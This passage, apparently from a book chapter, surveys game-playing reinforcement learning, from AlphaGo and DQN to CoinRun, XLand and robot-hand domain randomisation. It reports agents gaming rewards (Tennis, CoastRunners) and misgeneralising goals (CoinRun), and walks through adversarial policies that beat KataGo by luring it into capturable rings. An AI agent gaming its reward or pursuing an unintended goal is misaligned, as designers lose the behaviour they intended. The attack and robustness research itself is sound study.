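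The success of hill-climbing also depended on when the win requirement for challengers rose. When Pollack and Blair repeated the experiment ten times on the original schedule, only one network became competitive. All ten did when the requirement rose only after enough challengers were winning.

The experiment shows that a program could learn respectable backgammon without temporal differences, but not that hill-climbing could have reached master level. To reach that level, Tesauro needed better inputs and some search on top of his learning method. Pollack and Blair advised testing any successful method against the weakest possible alternative before crediting it. Tesauro did not expect the same program to master Go, though someone who gave all the credit to temporal differences might have. He wrote that in chess and Go the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it, and that experimenters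 would have to add the randomness that dice supply in backgammon.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Go took another two decades. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. A history by the Computer History Museum describes this match and Deep Blue's as milestones in the shift from symbolic AI to neural networks. AlphaGo still used search, but its neural networks determined where it searched.

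One network, the policy network, gave each legal move a probability. Another, the value network, estimated the chance of winning from a position. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, grew a tree of positions from the current one. On each pass the program followed moves down the tree until it reached a new position, evaluated it, and used the result to update the average value of every move along the path. In a common form of the method, the program follows the move with the highest value of

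Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value so far, P its probability from the policy network, n the number of times the search has tried it, N the total for all moves from that position, and c a constant. Suppose c = 1 and the search has made 100 passes through a position. It has tried move A 80 times, with Q = 0.55 and P = 0.5, and move B 20 times, with Q = 0.50 and P = 0.3.

- move A: 0.55 + 0.5 × 10 / 81 ≈ 0.61
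- move B: 0.50 + 0.3 × 10 / 21 ≈ 0.64

Although A looks better so far, the search tries B next because it has examined B less. A move that the policy network gives a very low probability gets few passes or none. This is the selective search that Shannon favoured, with a network instead of hand-written rules to choose the promising moves. It also avoids the old programs' worst fault, since a low probability delays a move without ruling it out for good.

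AlphaGo's policy network first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved by self-play. Its inputs included features its designers had chosen for Go. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero used no human games and started from random play. It trained its policy to match how often its search had tried each move, and its value estimate to predict the winner of the game. The search usually chose better moves than the policy alone, so imitating the search improved the policy, which in turn improved the next search.

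AlphaZero applied this procedure to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without redesigning it for each game. It added random noise to its choice of moves during training, much as Tesauro had expected. Programmers still gave it the rules, which its search used to work out the position after each move.

MuZero (2019) searched without the rules. Its network learned to predict the rewards, the good moves and the likely winner several moves ahead, without having to reconstruct the board. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and also learned Atari video games. MuZero still needed a working copy of each game to practise on. The method was more general, but both it and AlphaZero trained a separate network for every game, so a network trained on Go couldn't play chess.

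### How to beat KataGo

KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2019, learns much as AlphaZero does and is far stronger than any human in normal play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs they called adversaries solely to beat it.

An adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played weak early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it started to win.

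The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9% of games. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained a second adversary against the repaired version. This adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the ring by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. With 4,096 passes of search per move, which make it much stronger than the best humans, the original KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million passes, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer,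 it still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. Its training used about 14% as much compute as KataGo's. These results contradict an assumption behind Elo ratings, that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. If ordinary games put the adversary 2,000 rating points below KataGo, the Elo formula would predict about one win for the adversary per 100,000 games between them.

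Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned the trick. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo program on a public Go server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would normally make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other superhuman programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people have used the trick to beat several more.

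KataGo's millions of games against itself had not prepared it for an opponent that played badly in this way. Tesauro's warning about games without dice describes the danger well, except that KataGo's strategy was excellent against almost every other opponent.

### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the old adversary almost never won, but after more training it won 47% of games against the new network, again by capturing a ring.

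In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the updated KataGo. In the other, they replaced the usual convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained a new adversary against each defence.

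| Defence | Passes of search per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. All four attackers captured rings, varying the ring's size or the stones inside it in ways that would cause a human player little difficulty. Another attacker found a new trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. That attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version using 512 search passes per move, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

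The defences did make attacks require more computing. One new adversary beat the version with nine rounds of training in 81% of games at 512 passes per move, but in 4% at 4,096. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so training against a much larger collection of attacks might work. Tseng and colleagues had too few attacks to test this because finding them took so much computing.

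Changing the network had not helped, so the researchers suggested self-play as the likely cause. A program that only meets opponents that play as it does may never have to learn what makes a ring vulnerable.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ResTNet*, give some reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. They trained two small networks, one convolutional and one mixing convolutional and transformer layers, on a million games between strong human amateurs, without self-play. In games starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring, the original adversary beat the convolutional network 70% of the time and the mixed network 24% of the time. The convolutional network may have lost partly because it was a weaker player than KataGo, but rings may also be too rare in ordinary human games for a network to learn about them there. The mixed network is a promising partial defence,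 but the experiment didn't include training a new adversary against it, and earlier defences also did well until researchers trained new adversaries against them.

People have continued to use the trick. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that humans could now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them a nine-stone head start. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports the remark, but Ke did not demonstrate this in a controlled match. The programs remain well ahead in normal play. A month earlier Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start and many people in the Go world had still expected him to lose (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026).

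### Mathematics as a game

KataGo's network is useless outside Go and unreliable against some opponents within it, but the method behind it has been used well beyond Go. Between 2022 and 2024, DeepMind used versions of the method to look for algorithms and proofs by turning each search into a single-player game.

AlphaTensor (2022) searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. In AlphaTensor's game, the board is a three-dimensional array that records which entries of the two matrices contribute to each entry of the answer. On each move, the player subtracts a simple array that corresponds to one multiplication and loses one point. If the player reaches an array of zeros, the subtracted arrays add up to the original array, so the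 moves form a correct algorithm. AlphaTensor found one with 47 multiplications, although it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

AlphaDev (2023) built short sorting programs one machine instruction at a time and earned reward for correct and fast ones. It found a way to sort three numbers with 17 instructions instead of 18, and engineers added its routines to a widely used C++ library. A program this small is easy to check because three numbers can come in only 13 orders, including ties.

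AlphaProof (2024) wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In game terms, the position is what remains to be proved, and a move is the next step of the proof. To get enough practice problems, DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into many millions of Lean statements. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, taking up to three days on one of them. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, which brought the combined score to silver-medal level.

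In 1995 Tesauro wrote that applying the method to robot control or financial trading might mean losing the great advantage of games, a complete simulation with unlimited practice. He advised starting with problems that researchers could simulate. Mathematics more than meets this condition because there is no difference between the simulation and the real thing, so a proof that Lean accepts in training is also valid outside it.

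Exact checking also makes KataGo's kind of weakness much less harmful. AlphaTensor has no opponent steering it towards positions it misjudges. If its network misjudges an array, it may miss a good algorithm, but the check will reject any wrong one. AlphaProof's weak point is the translation, since a perfect proof of a badly translated statement proves the wrong thing. For the Olympiad, people translated the problems by hand.

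By 2025 the leading systems had moved away from the board-game design. A version of Google's language model Gemini reached a gold-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in ordinary English within the contest's time limit, and human judges marked them. An OpenAI model matched that score. Reinforcement learning was still part of the training, but neither model needed a translation into Lean. Language models have also produced many of the new mathematical results of 2026, often with Lean to check the proofs. It is hard to say how much tree search contributed, because the companies publish little about how they train their models.

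AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, kept the exact scoring but dropped the tree search. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. The procedure is closer to Pollack and Blair's hill-climbing than to AlphaZero, although a language model's suggestions are far better than random changes. As in backgammon, much of the success may be due to the kind of problem, in which the program gets feedback on how well it did after every attempt.

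## Atari games and generated levels

AlphaZero learned three board games with one procedure, but its designers had all three in mind when they wrote it. A few years earlier, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) at the University of Alberta had proposed a broader test of whether a learning method is general. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, they presented software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. They wanted games that were varied, interesting enough to resemble practical problems, and written by other people, so that researchers could not design the test to suit their own method.

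The Atari has a screen of 160 × 210 pixels, a joystick and button that allow 18 actions, and 128 bytes of memory. An emulator, which imitates the console on a modern computer, can run the games at up to 6,000 frames per second, 100 times the normal speed. The software turns every change in a game's score into reward for the agent.

Researchers who always test on the same games may keep adjusting a method until it suits those games. Bellemare and colleagues therefore tuned their methods on five games and tested them on 50 others chosen at random. One method, which tried to identify the objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five games but much worse on the new ones. Learning agents beat simple baselines, such as repeating one action, in 40 of the 55 games. In a mild case of specification gaming, the best policy in Tennis was to do nothing, because a player who refuses to serve cannot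 lose points.

### One method, 49 networks

DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, made the environment famous in 2015. DQN received the screen image, the score and the list of possible actions. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so the network took the last few frames as input. For each action, it estimated the total reward the agent would collect by taking that action now and playing well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. DQN usually chose the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes chose one at random to explore.

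As in TD-Gammon, training moved each estimate towards a better-informed one:

target = reward + γ × (highest estimate in the next situation)

The number γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.99 and DQN is playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The network gives "move left" an estimate of 5.0. The agent moves left, the ball hits a brick for one point, and the highest estimate in the next situation is 4.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 4.5 = 5.455, so training raises the estimate slightly from 5.0.

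DQN stored its experiences and learned from random samples of them, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and a network that learned from them in order would keep adjusting to whatever had just happened. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that DQN's performance deteriorated severely without this method. DQN also calculated its training targets with a second copy of the network that changed less often, so the targets did not shift with every correction. It counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1 so that the same settings could be used for games with very different scores.

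DeepMind compared DQN's scores with those of a professional human games tester and of random play:

normalised score = 100 × (DQN − random) / (human − random)

A normalised score of 0 matches random play, and 100 matches a human tester. DQN scored above 75 in more than half of the 49 games and beat earlier learning methods in 43. In Breakout it dug a tunnel through one end of the wall, so the ball bounced around behind the bricks and knocked many of them out.

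Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN a "general purpose learning agent", but, as with AlphaZero, only the method was general. DeepMind trained a new network for every game, each on 200 million frames. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues equate this to about 38 days of play at normal speed in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). For all 49 games, the total is more than five years. Kumaran and Hassabis also imagined asking an app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. The Atari results gave little reason to expect that from DQN, because planning a trip doesn't provide a running score or 200 million frames of practice.

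Later methods did better on the games on which DQN had failed, such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must do many things correctly before earning any points. Plaat dates success on a set of 57 games to 2020, with a system that used an extra controller to manage learning in each game. But researchers had not always tuned and tested their systems on separate games. Machado and colleagues found that some had chosen their settings using the whole collection, and that others had tuned them for each game.

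### Replaying memorised moves

Most Atari games contain no randomness. They always start in the same state, and the same sequence of joystick moves always leads to the same result. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a good sequence, without reacting to anything on the screen.

To test how far this could go, some of the environment's developers wrote a program called the Brute. It recorded every sequence of moves it tried and the reward that followed. In each game it repeated the best sequence so far, occasionally trying a random move in case it led to a higher reward. In an earlier test, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

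Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called sticky actions. At every frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. A player watching the screen can correct for this short delay, but a recorded sequence soon goes wrong. If the sequence changes direction 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%.

The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of training, with and without sticky actions.

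| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the normal versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN. With sticky actions, the Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN's hardly changed.

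DQN therefore did not need exact repetition to learn these games. But it was both trained and tested with sticky actions, so the comparison does not show what a network trained on the normal games had learned. Sticky actions also do not change a game's layout. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2018 study of mazes in which sticky actions often failed to stop agents from memorising particular levels.

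### Rearranging Breakout

A more demanding test is to change the game after training. *Schema Networks* (2017) tested A3C, another deep reinforcement learning method, this way on Breakout. When the experimenters moved the paddle up by a few pixels, A3C averaged 0.6 points if it received only the picture, and 11.1 if it also received the objects' positions. The paper's own system averaged 41.4. It learned causal rules, such as which collisions destroy a brick, and used them to plan its moves.

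This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper gives no score for A3C on normal Breakout, so it is unclear how much the shifted paddle lowered its score. A3C had also trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what DQN had for each game, and may not have played the normal version well either. The rule-learning system also had the advantage of being given a list of objects, so it never had to find them in a picture.

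A second experiment is more informative because both systems trained until they stopped improving. Agents gained a point for hitting a brick in any of six colours and lost a point for hitting one in either of two others. The colours were mixed during training, but in the test all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. An agent that had learned which colours earned points should have aimed for the good side. The rule-learning system did so and averaged 5.8 points. A3C showed no preference for either side, and averaged 1.6 points with information about objects and −3.8 without it.

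Experiments with Toybox, a rewritten set of Atari games that researchers can alter, gave mixed results. In *ToyBox* (2018), Breakout agents coped well when the ball started at unfamiliar angles. They failed only when it started horizontally and bounced from side to side without reaching the bricks or the paddle. But *Toybox* (2019) reports that agents hit the ball to predictable places however the bricks were arranged. This casts some doubt on the idea that Breakout agents dig a tunnel through the bricks on purpose, since a habit of hitting the ball towards one side would also produce a tunnel.

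### Thousands of levels

Altering games by hand gives researchers only a few new versions to test. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI used a generator to make as many levels as they wanted for CoinRun, a game that ends if the player hits an obstacle on the way to the coin.

Cobbe's team trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one agent on a new level every time. Each agent trained for 256 million steps and was then tested on new levels without further training. The team repeated the whole experiment five times. They used two kinds of neural network, a small one with the same design as DQN's and a deeper one called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of new levels that each network completed and its generalisation gap in percentage points.

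| Training levels | Small network: new levels | Small network: gap | Deeper network: new levels | Deeper network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

With 100 training levels, both networks completed over 99% of those levels but only two-thirds of the new ones. With 16,000, the gap between training and new levels was below two points for both networks. The deeper network had become much better at new levels and stayed near 98% on its training levels, but about a third of the reduction in the small network's gap came from its training score falling from 99% to 89%.

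How many levels an agent needs depends on the game. The deeper network's gap fell below one point with 8,000 levels in CoinRun. In a maze game, a version of the network with added memory needed 64,000. A general way of navigating mazes may be harder to learn than a general way of jumping over obstacles, or maze routes may be easier to memorise.

Cobbe and colleagues also looked for ways to generalise better from only 500 levels. They tried several methods that were already common in image recognition:

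- penalising large weights in the network
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training
- covering parts of the picture with randomly coloured rectangles
- batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside the network on a similar scale

All of these methods helped, and combining three of them worked slightly better than using one alone. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of them. The researchers did this either by sometimes replacing the agent's action with a random one or by rewarding the agent for varying its actions. They expected the benefit to vary widely between games, which may explain why sticky actions had not worked in the earlier maze study.

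Much of the same team then made Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, to check whether CoinRun was unusual. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels before they played new levels as well as the ones they had trained on. Larger networks again generalised better. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also improved agents' performance on the training levels. The researchers thought the easier levels in a large set taught skills the agents could use on the harder ones.

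One Procgen experiment imitated Atari by training agents on a fixed sequence of levels. Agents started at the first level and moved on only after completing each one. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but a test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Atari games are not exactly like this, since sections can repeat and some games have only one screen, but the result shows that an agent's score on a fixed sequence can rise without the agent learning the game.

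### The coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained CoinRun agents on thousands of levels with the coin in its usual place, at the right-hand end. When they put the coin at random places in new levels, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Langosco and colleagues call this "goal misgeneralisation". The agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. Unlike the CoastRunners boat, which earned a high score through specification gaming, the CoinRun agents had a correct reward but earned little of it.

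Researchers could not have found the problem by scoring agents on normal levels, where the coin is at the right-hand end. Suppose one agent has learned to reach the coin and another to reach the right-hand end. On these levels, both take the same route and earn the same reward. The reward therefore doesn't favour either agent during training, and both have the same generalisation gap, however many normal levels the researchers test.

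An agent can get the coin in the altered levels without seeking it, because a player who runs through the whole level will often touch it by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a normally trained agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was less likely to die on the way.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to "move right". In training there was always a wall just beyond the coin, so the agent might have learned to head for the wall instead. When they made the wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. However, the part of the network that estimated future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so the same training had taught it a different substitute for the coin than it taught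 the part that chose actions.

Agents made similar mistakes in other games. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. In another maze, agents earned reward for opening chests, which took one key each. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training, so it made sense to collect every key. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect every key, including those they could not use.

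The researchers wanted a definition that would distinguish these mistakes from simple incompetence. They compared two explanations of an agent's path: that it was pursuing some goal, or that it was following a rule with no goal. Under their definition, an agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low but a goal explains its path better. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of more than 99.9% that an agent heading for its target's old location was pursuing a goal, compared with about 7% for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation is impractical for larger environments.

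"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that goal misgeneralisation could be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can do more damage in pursuit of the wrong goal. This kind of failure also requires some capability. In CoinRun, an agent trained on a hundred levels may get stuck on a new one, whereas an agent trained on thousands can reach the end of almost any level and so has the skill to run past the coin. Training on more levels, the usual remedy for overfitting, can therefore leave an agent better able to pursue the wrong goal.

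### Moving it a little in training

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents went for the moved coin much more often in the test, and randomising its position in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, and this was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in a level.

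Agents in the maze with the cheese needed more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear within a region around the top right corner and gradually enlarged that region. The agents improved, but they kept treating the corner as a clue until the region was quite large, so we can't assume the 2% figure holds for other games.

Designers of generated levels have to know what to vary. They can easily move a coin once they notice that it is always in the same place, but a generator for a more complicated world may keep hundreds of things constant, and its designers may not have thought of most of them. The method in *CoinRun* (2023) tries to avoid this problem by letting the agent keep learning on the altered levels without any information about reward. The paper reports that this agent did go for the coin. But the agent had to see the altered levels first, so the method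 would help only if someone noticed the change or the agent kept learning while in use.

### From levels to whole worlds

DeepMind varied the games as well as the levels. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a three-dimensional simulation that generates landscapes and multiplayer games. An agent could not learn a single fixed goal such as "move right", because the goal changed from game to game and the agent received it as part of its input.

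Some XLand games are much harder than others, so an average of raw scores would have meant little. The researchers scaled each score to what was achievable in that game and looked at how the agent did across the whole range, including its worst games. They trained agents in generations, each of which began by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. The final agents failed completely on only a small share of held-out games, and people could not do those games either. The agents learned without any recordings of human play.

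*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) used a later version of XLand to train AdA, an agent that could improve during testing. AdA played the same unfamiliar task several times and remembered its earlier attempts. Its developers compared it with human players on 30 hand-designed tasks kept out of training. Both improved with repeated attempts. AdA improved on more than 80% of the tasks, and on most tasks it improved at least as fast as the people.

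This is a more useful kind of generalisation than the CoinRun agents had, because an agent that can learn from a failed attempt does not need training that covers every situation. But the held-out tasks took place in XLand, with the same controls, physics and kinds of objects as in training, so Chollet's objection to CoinRun applies here too.

Commercial video games offer more variety, and DeepMind's SIMA agents play them with a keyboard and mouse, as people do. Google DeepMind's announcement *SIMA 2* (November 2025) presents the second version, which combines the original agent with the language model Gemini. It can discuss a goal with the player and work out the steps, whereas the first version mostly followed short instructions. It also carried out tasks in two games it had not been trained on: ASKA, about Viking settlers, and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft. Bolton, Lerchner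 and colleagues (2025) add in *SIMA 2* that the agent could teach itself new skills in an unfamiliar game, with Gemini suggesting the tasks and judging the attempts.

It is hard to say how unfamiliar these games were. SIMA 2 had not practised Minecraft, but people have written a great deal about it, and Gemini was trained on text about many subjects. The agent may have started with the knowledge that wood comes from trees and that making a pickaxe requires wood. Such knowledge is useful in practice, because a household robot could use it too, but it makes the result a poor measure of how well an agent can learn a game nobody has described.

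Worlds that a model generates on request avoid part of this problem. DeepMind also tested SIMA 2 in scenes from Genie 3, a model that turns a description or picture into an explorable world, and the agent could find its way and follow instructions. In October 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a successor with sound and more advanced physics. Such a generator can produce far more variety than XLand, but its worlds also share recurring patterns. An agent trained in them could come to depend on those patterns, as the CoinRun agents depended on the position of the coin.

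In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four copies of a general-purpose language model into a newly generated Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. Nobody had trained the agents to play Minecraft or assigned them roles. They divided up the work through the game's chat and a shared memory.

The agents played entirely by writing programs, 2,783 in all, using Mineflayer, a public library for controlling Minecraft characters. They had iron tools after 14 minutes and reached the dragon's world after about 13 and a half hours. Destroying the ten crystals that heal the dragon took another 13 hours. They died 605 times and took 27 hours and 14 minutes in total to kill the dragon.

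Reaching the dragon takes a long series of steps, each of which depends on earlier ones, and the agents kept to their goal for more than a day without human help. This is far beyond what DQN or the CoinRun agents could do. Faldor and colleagues argue that large software projects demand the same long-term planning and coordination. The comparison is reasonable for the programming, since the agents did real programming. But the agents could carry on after 605 deaths because a Minecraft character comes back to life, and few companies would accept so many failures from software already in use.

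Mineflayer gives a program the positions of blocks and creatures as data, so the agents, unlike SIMA 2, did not have to recognise them on a screen or react within a fraction of a second. This was also a single run, on the Easy setting, in one of the world's best-documented games. Running the same team in many worlds would show how reliably it can win. Changing the recipes or the creatures' behaviour, as researchers had changed the position of CoinRun's coin, would show how much the team relied on what people had already written about the game.

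## A robot hand and language models trained in simulation

SIMA 2 and the Minecraft agents acted only in games. In 2018 and 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained a neural network in a simulator and then used it to control a real robot hand. Since 2025, other groups have trained language models on simple games and then given them mathematics problems. In both kinds of experiment, the trained program itself has to work outside its training environment, which AlphaZero's networks never did.

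### Domain randomisation

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI used a five-fingered hand from the Shadow Robot Company to turn a block in its palm until the block matched a target orientation, and then to turn it to the next one. Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than a physical hand can provide. A simulator can provide that practice, but it never matches a real hand exactly. A policy that learns to push just hard enough for the simulated friction might drop a real block that is more slippery.

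Domain randomisation varies the simulator's properties so that the policy cannot depend on any single value:

1. The researchers list properties that the simulator may have wrong, such as the friction of the fingertips, the weight of the block or the delay before a motor responds.
2. They choose a range for each property.
3. At the start of every practice run, the simulator draws a random value from each range.
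4. Training favours policies that do well across all these versions.
5. The researchers run the finished policy on the real hand, which they hope will resemble one more variation.

The policy does not receive the random values, so it needs memory to adapt to them. For example, if the last push turned the block too far, the next one should be gentler.

A separate network estimated the object's position from three cameras. In a later version of the project, described in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained two such networks, one on pictures with random lighting, colours and camera angles, and one without these variations. The network trained without the variations misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4° in simulated pictures but by 129° in real ones, about as badly as random guessing. The other network's error was 6.5° in simulation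 and 7.8° in reality.

People had spent months manually adjusting the ranges for the 2018 policy. The policy averaged 18.8 goals in a row on the real hand, out of a possible 50. When OpenAI ran the same policy again in 2019, it averaged only 4.0, presumably because the researchers had since modified the hand and its surroundings.

### Letting the ranges grow

Automatic domain randomisation removes most of this adjustment. Training starts with a single version of the simulator, based on measurements of the real hand, and a program widens the ranges of the simulator's parameters as the policy improves.

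Suppose the cube's width currently varies between 5.6 and 5.8 cm. The program sets the width to 5.8 cm, draws all the other properties at random and runs the policy. After enough of these runs, it averages the number of goals reached. If the average is above an upper threshold, it raises the upper limit of the range, perhaps to 5.9 cm. If the average is below a lower threshold, it reduces that limit to 5.7 cm. The program adjusts both ends of every range in this way. By the end of training, the Rubik's cube varied in width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, and gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s², around a true value of 9.8.

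Akkaya and colleagues compared this with hand-set ranges on the block task. The table gives the average number of goals reached in a row, out of 50.

| Training | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two policies with equal training did about equally well in simulation, so nobody could have predicted from those scores that one would do five times as well on the real hand. Each average on the real hand comes from only ten trials, but the difference is large.

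To measure how varied the training was, the researchers averaged the logarithm of the width of every range:

breadth = (1/d) × sum over all d properties of log(upper limit − lower limit)

Doubling every range adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the breadth. The two-week automatic run had a breadth of 0.126, and the hand-set ranges had a breadth of at most −0.348. The difference is at least 0.474, so the automatic ranges were typically at least 1.6 times as wide. Starting with narrow ranges also helped. New policies trained on wide ranges from the beginning learned more slowly, and those trained on the widest ranges learned the slowest.

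### The Rubik's cube

A Rubik's cube is harder to simulate than a block because its 26 visible pieces rub against one another and can lock together. OpenAI's researchers built a rough model of the cube and relied on automatic randomisation to compensate for the model's errors.

An existing program, Kociemba's solver, worked out the moves to solve the puzzle. These became a series of subgoals, each either a quarter turn of the top face or a "flip" that brought a different face to the top. The network learned only how to move the fingers to achieve the next subgoal. It received the fingertip positions from a motion-capture system and, in most tests, the angle of each face from sensors inside the cube.

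In the main tests, the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is about as hard as solving a scrambled one and easier to set up. The full scramble took 43 subgoals: 26 turns and 17 flips. The researchers also counted how often the hand achieved at least 22 subgoals, or half the scramble. They ran ten trials of each policy.

| Training | Face angles from | Average subgoals | Half scramble | Full scramble |
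|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, longest run | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic ranges, longest run | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best policy had the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. It succeeded in only 20% of attempts, but each attempt required completing 43 subgoals in a row. If every subgoal had the same chance p of success, then p^43 = 0.2, so p would be about 96%. A 90% success rate would require p to be about 99.8%.

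There is good evidence that the policy adapted as it worked. In simulation, it eventually needed about four seconds per flip, 1.6 seconds less than for its first. When the researchers erased its memory mid-trial, it slowed down again. They also trained a small network that used the memory to predict whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with more than 80% accuracy. The real hand could still make several moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, though they did not measure how much worse it did.

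### Which gaps randomisation covers

Randomisation is useful for quantities that the simulator includes but whose true values are uncertain, such as friction and weight, but it cannot add a missing mechanism. In the 2018 simulator, the last two joints of each finger bent by roughly the same amount, while in the real hand one bends before the other. Varying friction would not have corrected this, so OpenAI's researchers added tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers. They also applied random disturbances to imitate effects they had not modelled, but this only works for effects that the disturbances resemble.

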